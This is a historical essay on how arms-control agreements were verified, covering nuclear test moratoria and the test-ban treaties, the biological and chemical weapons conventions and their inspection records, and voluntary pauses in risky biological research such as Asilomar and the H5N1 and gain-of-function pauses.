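*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The fallout alarmed people around the world, especially after an American hydrogen bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put President Dwight Eisenhower under pressure to do the same.

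Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to study how to monitor a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent treaty would begin on 31 October. All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, before the talks, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in November.

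Nobody built the 170 posts. Each side relied on its own instruments and spies, and in April 1961 the head of the CIA told President John F. Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". The promises not to test were also weak. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although he chose not to resume. France, which had never joined the moratorium, began testing in 1960, and the Soviet government warned in May 1961 that it would resume if France continued.

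In July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to end the moratorium. According to the American Institute of Physics history *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov was the only person who openly objected. The first explosion followed on 1 September, 49 hours after the public announcement according to Time's *Russia*. American acoustic sensors detected it almost immediately.

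The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months. One of them, on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 megatons and remains the largest human-made explosion. Figures in Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* show that tests between 1961 and 1965 produced more than three-quarters of the total yield of Soviet tests from 1949 to 1990.

The United States took much longer to resume atmospheric testing. The US Air Force had disbanded its atmospheric testing group on 16 August, about two weeks before the Soviet Union resumed tests. Kennedy wanted to respond with an explosion larger than the first Soviet one, but by 15 September his officials could arrange only a 2.6-kiloton underground test. American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series started.

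### An unverified moratorium with preparations continuing

In an address printed in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy blamed the moratorium's collapse on secret Soviet preparations, which he said had gone on for many months while Soviet diplomats negotiated. He said the United States would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected keeping American laboratories on standby, arguing that top scientists in a free society would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen.

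His account of American weakness was accurate. Thorn and Westervelt (1987) recall in *Hydronuclear Experiments* that much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had moved to other work within a year. The evidence about Soviet intentions is less clear. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Soviet workers began digging test tunnels on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1960, but the first test in them took place in 1964. A government that planned to keep the moratorium might still have dug the tunnels in case its rival broke it.

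The inspections then under discussion would not have prevented the surprise. Inspectors were to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union was designing bombs in laboratories and then tested them openly. Detecting the preparations would have required access to the laboratories, which neither side was willing to give. Staying ready to test was a more practical protection, and Kennedy eventually adopted it. In January 1963 he said that the United States was "maintaining the capability and readiness" to resume at any time (Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). But when both sides stay ready, either can also break out of a moratorium more quickly.

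The breakout did little immediate harm to American security. Kennedy acknowledged that the tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, though he feared that another series might do so if the West made no progress. The United States already had a large arsenal, so it could tolerate losing eight months. An unverified moratorium would be far more dangerous for a technology in which an eight-month lead could be decisive.

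The moratorium also suited the United States better than the Soviet Union, which was behind and therefore had more to gain by breaking it. American scientific advisers had predicted in 1958 that a halt would leave the United States ahead in nearly every size of weapon. Shortly after the Soviet Union resumed testing, one of its diplomats complained that the Americans had carried out over a hundred tests and his own country 70.

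### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

The main obstacle to a complete ban was that a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. In 1960 they asked for about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. They lowered their request to as few as 12 in 1961, but late that year the Soviet Union rejected inspections altogether. By early 1963 it would again accept two or three, while the Americans were asking for eight to ten. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five.

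Part of the American demand was based on a mistake. After a series of tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that earthquakes resembling small explosions were far more common in the Soviet Union than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the figures, but secrecy hid the error for several years.

Another worry was decoupling, or exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. Eisenhower's science adviser warned him in 1959 that a decoupled 100-kiloton test might in theory produce the same signal as an ordinary half-kiloton one. But even a 10-kiloton test would have required a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

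Eisenhower also saw inspectors as a way to open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev later wrote that they would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". A compromise on four inspections a year might have satisfied the seismologists, but it would not have settled this conflict over Soviet secrecy. The US military chiefs also wanted to keep testing, and their opposition could have defeated a complete ban in the Senate.

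The three governments settled for a ban that each could monitor from outside the others' territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It ended most of the fallout, but testing continued underground. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) describes how atmospheric tests there ended in 1962 and underground ones began in 1964. The Soviet Union carried out 478 of its 727 tests after 1965. France and China refused to sign and together carried out more than 70 further atmospheric tests. The treaty therefore succeeded as a public health measure but left much weapons development unrestrained.

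### The moratoria of the 1990s and the 1996 treaty

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped testing in August 1985, but the United States continued, and he resumed after about 18 months. The end of the Cold War made a joint halt possible. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, the last British one in 1991 and the last American one in 1992. France paused in 1992 but ran a final series in 1995 and 1996, and China tested until July 1996. Hall (2026), in the campaigner's history *30 years later*, notes that French and Chinese insistence on final tests strained the treaty talks.

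The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It can take effect only when 44 named states with nuclear weapons or nuclear technology have ratified it. Kommersant reports that 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, including only 35 of the 44 required. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

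Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. No state that signed the treaty has openly tested since signing. The treaty does not fully explain the decline, because the five largest nuclear powers had already stopped or were about to stop, and computers were making tests less necessary. But it gave them a common rule and a way to monitor one another.

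### How the monitoring network works

The treaty organisation in Vienna is completing a network of 337 stations and laboratories, more than 90% of which already operate. It uses four methods:

- 170 seismic stations record waves in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, so the two usually produce different patterns.
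- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear, which an explosion in the atmosphere can send around the world.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are meant to detect gases such as xenon as well. Another 16 laboratories analyse samples.

The organisation costs its members roughly $130 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of what ICAN estimates the nuclear-armed states spent on their weapons in 2025. North Korea's tests have been the network's main trial. The yields below are approximate outside estimates, because North Korea has not published reliable figures and the signal from an explosion of a given size varies with its depth and the surrounding rock.

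| Test | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | less than 1 |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–5 |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–14 |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 6–14 |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 10–25 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 100–250 |

Seismic stations detected all six North Korean tests, including the small one in 2006, when much of the network was unfinished. Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but cannot prove that it was nuclear. Xenon can provide that proof, and two weeks after the 2006 test a station in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a release from North Korea. The gas does not always escape, however, and the network found none after the 2009 test.

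### Explosions too small to detect

Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, told Kommersant in November 2026 that the network can now detect a nuclear explosion of 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. He expected the network to improve further but said it would never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

American scientists showed during the first moratorium how small a nuclear experiment can be. In 1959 they discovered that four types of warhead might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off the conventional explosive inside. To investigate, Los Alamos carried out 35 underground experiments with real explosive and a reduced amount of uranium or plutonium, increasing it in small steps. The largest released nuclear energy equal to 0.4 pounds of explosive, less than a two-millionth of the monitoring network's present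 detection threshold. Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that they were not weapon tests, and the outside world hardly noticed them for more than a decade.

Such tiny experiments have limited military use. Thorn and Westervelt, both weapons scientists, say that they contribute almost nothing to designing new warheads of the modern type. Designers could learn more from tests with yields of tens or hundreds of tonnes, and decoupling could hide somewhat larger ones. Treaty members could ask a suspected state for an explanation or demand an on-site inspection, but only once the treaty is in force. In November 2026 some 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia with 150 tonnes of equipment.

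The United States has accused China of testing in secret and has published data on a suspicious explosion at China's Lop Nor site. China denies the accusation. Without an inspection, outsiders have to judge a weak signal partly by how far they trust the government making the claim.

### What replaced testing

States that stopped testing gave up the surest way to prove a new design and to find faults in an old one. In 1959, Los Alamos was worried about the safety of some warheads. Engineers could fix one of them because they had already tested a safer version at full power, but another had to wait until tests resumed. In 1966, an American bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in one of its bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the earlier fix had cut the risk of a nuclear explosion by a factor of over a thousand.

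A 1987 paper concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into "serious trouble" when it stops testing. That was reasonable at the time, but computers have improved enormously since. The United States now simulates explosions, compresses plutonium in experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and uses a $3.5 billion laser facility to study the conditions inside a warhead. Technicians also take apart a sample of warheads each year and replace ageing parts. The heads of the weapons laboratories report annually on the arsenal and have not so far said that it needs explosive tests.

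The Clinton administration expected this programme to cost about $4.5 billion a year. Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, $19.1 billion for weapons work in 2024. Most of that pays for refurbishing warheads, building new ones and modernising factories, much of which the United States would do even if it still tested. The research that most directly replaces testing costs roughly $3 billion. Russia and China publish no comparable budgets.

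The United States has carried out over 1,000 tests and China about 45, so American designers have far more data to check their simulations against. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

### Threats to resume testing, 2023 to 2026

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023 to match the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia said it would not test unless the United States did, and it still operates its 32 monitoring facilities and sends their data to the treaty's organization in Vienna.

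In October 2025 President Trump told the Department of War (the Pentagon) to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant missile flight tests. He then said Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing and the United States should not be the only country not testing. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

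On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced an underground blast of chemical explosives in Nevada, meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. According to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026), the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion, the kind China has been accused of conducting. Afterwards, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the US government had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

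By late 2026 no country had announced a nuclear explosion since Trump's order, and the last confirmed one was still North Korea's in September 2017. In November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing and that Russia would respond if another country tested (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). Because Russia and the United States both make their restraint depend on whether others test, even an explosion too small to confirm could give one of them a reason to resume testing.

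## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, each ban an entire class of weapons. They differ mainly in inspection. The BWC has no inspectors, while under the CWC an organisation in The Hague inspects arsenals and factories. The history of the two bans is some of the best evidence of how much inspection adds, even though chemical weapons could not end civilisation. They harm only the people the poison reaches, whereas some diseases spread from person to person.

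### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, destroy its stocks and convert the factories to peaceful work, whatever other countries did. The United States sacrificed little because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a ban might keep poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. Nixon also backed the principles of a British draft treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972.

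The BWC forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers germs created after 1972, but the same culture can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a survey by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three working layers of compliance (legal duties, political commitments and voluntary measures) and an "elusive" fourth, verification.

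### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and enlarged its weapons programme soon afterwards. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that researched, developed and produced biological weapons. The whole programme is estimated to have employed tens of thousands of people at its height. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) reports that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a good deal of intelligence about the programme, but not enough to make their leaders confront Moscow.

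The most visible sign of the programme was an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, where anthrax killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. When reports of the outbreak reached the Western press, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepts from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military facility in the city, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Soviet account was hard to disprove because anthrax was common among livestock in the region. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 persuaded several American scientists that it was plausible.

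Some of those scientists later settled most of the question by working out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes their two visits to the city, in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They also traced survivors, and identified 77 patients in all, 11 of whom had lived.

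The team knew where 66 of these patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of the 66 had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended a military reserve course inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom blew from that direction again that month. Sheep and cows had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 km from the facility. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

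People fell ill along the path of one day's wind, which tainted meat would not explain, so the evidence for an airborne release from Compound 19 is very strong. That evidence did not by itself prove a violation of the treaty. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine, which the BWC allows, and Meselson and colleagues could not establish what work was going on there or what caused the release. They also had to wait 13 years to investigate, until a new government let them in. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct an accident, but they have much less evidence to examine if a secret programme has no accidents.

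### The site visits of the 1990s

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account was detailed enough for President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to challenge the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited British and American experts to visit.

The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent so long negotiating the terms that the Soviet authorities had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming the rooms were under quarantine. At another, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors left convinced that the programme was real, though the Soviet authorities had not admitted it.

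A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. It saw derelict equipment from before 1969, which Soviet officials presented as evidence that the United States had mothballed its programme instead of ending it. But Ken Alibek, a member of the team and then the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and that the visit persuaded him they had stopped. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and became another important source on the Soviet programme.

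In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia declared that it had stopped its offensive research and agreed to visits to non-military sites at any time. British and American teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994. Three showed signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production plants in hardened buildings. The teams could not follow up everything they saw, because Russia defined a "site" by legal ownership. If a suspicious building next door belonged to another organisation, seeing it would have meant giving up another visit.

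In return, Russian inspectors visited two plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have revealed anything of commercial value, but says they sent "shock waves" through the American drug industry. A British firm handled a similar visit comfortably with help from government advisers. The arrangement then broke down over access to Russia's military laboratories, which Russia never opened to the British and Americans. Western governments limited their pressure on Russia because they did not want to weaken President Boris Yeltsin, whose hold on power was uncertain.

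### Why biology is hard to inspect

Inspectors of nuclear material can compare what a country has with what its plants could have made. That method is much weaker for living organisms, because they multiply. A government could destroy its stock in front of inspectors but keep a small, easily hidden amount and grow more later. Vaccine factories also use much of the same equipment as weapons plants, so inspectors may need to see documents, question staff and analyse samples to find out what a room is for. These checks can reveal the information a drug company most wants to keep from its competitors.

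UN inspectors in Iraq showed that a determined search can still uncover a hidden weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they established that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But this took the inspectors four years, even with sweeping rights of access that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that no state has accepted voluntarily.

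### The failed inspection protocol

Iraq's programme and the end of the Cold War encouraged BWC members to try to add verification to the treaty. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) recounts the attempt. A panel of government experts assessed 21 possible measures and concluded in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty, although some of the technology was not ready. Negotiators then held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Their draft still had more than 1,000 disputed passages when the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise. Its main elements were compulsory declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations.

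More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries spoke in favour of using Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision, according to *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims). The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. Its main reasons, according to *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), were that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Mahley added that his government could not support the text "even with changes". *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) notes that other countries knew the United States disliked the draft, but few had expected it to reject the whole negotiation too.

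The first American reason has some force. Officials with notice of a visit can hide much, as they did in 1991, and a clean report might make a cheating state look compliant. But during the visits of the 1990s, inspectors also found rooms and equipment that their hosts could not explain, and they would have had more to question if the hosts had already filed a declaration. The argument about business secrets is weaker, because American chemical and pharmaceutical plants were already subject to the CWC, which lets a company cover sensitive equipment during an inspection. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq, thought that chemical firms had accepted inspection partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in making weapons, and that drug companies did not share this guilt.

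Secret defence research may also have influenced the decision. Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that some American biodefence projects came close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomatic sources who said that the United States had left this work out of its yearly declarations. The projects may well have been legal, but they show the problem with a rule based on purpose, because other governments could only take the American explanation on trust.

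Defenders of the rejection replied that the talks would have failed anyway, because some countries were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the treaty. Some evidence supports this. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states called for a return to the old draft with all its brackets. But besides rejecting the text, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. It did so at the treaty's review conference that December, less than two hours before the scheduled close, and the dismayed delegates adjourned for a year.

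### The working group of 2022 to 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the BWC. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the result. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they are to finishing, because every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails.

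CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the remaining disputes, which include trade sanctions, the use of consensus in new bodies, and whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding. Iran and Russia raised objections in earlier sessions, and the United States queried the words "legally-binding". The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Agreement would create a scientific advisory body, a scheme for international co-operation and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification, but not an inspectorate.

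### How chemical inspections work

The CWC has had an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), from the beginning. Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and any commercial plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. The listed chemicals range from those with almost no peaceful use, which face the strictest rules, to those that industry makes in bulk. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

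Inspectors watch on site as weapons are destroyed and make routine visits to a couple of hundred commercial plants a year. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on that country's territory at short notice. The accused country cannot refuse, but it can shield secrets unrelated to the complaint. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

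No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser. The option of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating even if no one uses it, but nobody knows how well such inspections would work.

### Destroying 72,000 tonnes

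Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American chemical munition, and OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total of 72,304 tonnes. The treaty then had 193 members, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not among them.

Destroying the chemical weapons took far longer than the treaty's drafters planned. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In 1985, before the treaty existed, Congress ordered the destruction of most American stocks, and the Army first expected to finish in 1994 for less than $2 billion. The final cost was about $40 billion, or roughly $1.4 million per tonne of poison. Much of the delay came from opposition by people living near the depots, who feared the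 smoke from incinerators. In Kentucky and Colorado, they persuaded Congress to pay for other methods, which took years to develop. Russia needed foreign money, and Germany alone spent more than €350 million helping to destroy other countries' stocks, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention survived even though the two largest owners of chemical weapons missed their deadlines for destroying them by years. Inspectors could confirm that the remaining weapons were in storage and that their number was falling, so other members could treat the delay as a problem of money and engineering. Under the BWC, nobody could have distinguished slow destruction from a secret decision to keep the weapons.

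### Violations in Syria and elsewhere

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after an attack near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people, by some counts more than 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams shipped the most dangerous chemicals out of the country during the civil war, and most of the declared stock was gone within a year.

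Syria had not declared everything. Investigations by the UN and the OPCW found that government forces went on to use sarin and chlorine (i24NEWS, *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria and its ally Russia denied this. Chlorine is particularly difficult for inspectors because water companies everywhere need it. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end one joint investigation. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, and OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty against any member.

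Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them into places they had never been able to enter, and more than 100 sites beyond the original 26 may have been involved in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's vote, AP (2026) reported. The following month inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Similarly, Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, but hidden stocks came to light only after its ruler fell in 2011.

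Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire chemical stockpile. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. OPCW members added that family of chemicals to the treaty's lists the next year. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the organisation's executive council. Starting a year later, OPCW laboratories have found riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare, in samples that Ukraine collected at the front. No one has been able to force Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, to accept a wider investigation.

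### How much difference inspection made

Inspection seems to have been better at limiting how much members could hide than at stopping them from using what they kept. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological programme for more than 15 years after the BWC took effect, and other governments could only guess at its size. In Syria, inspectors removed most of the arsenal, and the weapons found since 2024 are a small fraction of it, although the search continues. The comparison is inexact because the Soviet Union was a superpower and Syria was a weak state that needed Russia's protection. The countries with the most chemical weapons also had ageing stocks that their armed forces no longer wanted.

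The BWC achieved more than its lack of inspectors would suggest. CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. Besides the Soviet Union's, the best-documented offensive programmes after 1975 were those of Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and of South Africa under apartheid. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having programmes today. The treaty is not the only reason the list is short, since germs are unreliable weapons and several countries had lost interest before 1972. But no government now admits to having biological weapons, and an arsenal that must be kept secret is of little use as a deterrent.

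The bans also differ in how much undetected cheating their members can tolerate. A few dozen hidden chemical bombs could kill thousands of people but would not threaten the survival of most countries, so the CWC can be useful even if its inspectors miss some. A single hidden laboratory working on a contagious disease could do much greater harm, and the BWC gives nobody the right to inspect it.

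## Pauses in biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention does not restrict peaceful research, even on dangerous germs. Limits on that research have come from scientists who agreed to stop and from governments that stopped funding it. Three such pauses have occurred since 1974, all narrow and temporary. Since 2024, many biologists have also asked their colleagues never to create one kind of organism.

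### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

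That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The scientists decided, over some objections, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, required stronger containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few.

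The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no laboratory is known to have broken it. Compliance was easier because the technique was so new that few laboratories could use it, most of them relied on public grants, and the people asking for restraint were leaders of the field who would be delaying their own work. Commercial interest was also only beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, and Genentech, the first big company to use it, opened in 1976. The moratorium did not restrain the secret Soviet weapons programme.

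The guidelines probably delayed research more than the moratorium did. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security British laboratory, because it lacked the containment that American rules required. Genentech avoided the problem by using chemically synthesized DNA, and its insulin reached patients in 1982. The delay to medicine was therefore a couple of years at most, and NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience showed the work to be safer than many had feared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it as a false alarm. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and finding out was worth a few months' delay. The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes some paperwork for low-risk research (NIH's *Request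 for Comment* (2026)).

### The bird flu pause of 2012 to 2013

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Critics feared that the new viruses could start a deadly pandemic if they escaped, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). In January 2012 some 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the work to the public and to let governments review their policies (Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*).

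The 60-day pause lasted a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced its end on 23 January 2013 in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (2013), but only for countries that had dealt with the safety questions (CIDRAP, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). The United States had not yet done so, and work there stayed on hold (HealthDay, *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*, 2013).

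A few laboratories lost a year of work to the pause, which gave the American government time to write a review procedure for H5N1 grants. It had two weaknesses as a safeguard. The researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when they had met the conditions for resuming. The pause also did not apply to existing results, so both disputed papers came out in full in the spring of 2012.

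### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In June 2014 dozens of staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. A few weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new properties. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives accidents at government laboratories as the reason. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

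The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) halted work it had under contract, but said at the time that it could only ask researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. NIH later exempted ten of them, including several that aimed to develop mice for testing MERS treatments. The other eleven, eight on influenza and three on MERS, remained stopped until the pause ended.

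The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when HHS adopted a review procedure for research likely to create, transfer or use "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogens. NIH or another funding agency first judged a proposal's scientific merit, then sent it to a panel of government experts if it thought the project met the definition. HHS lists only four projects that the panel reviewed, two of which the pause had interrupted.

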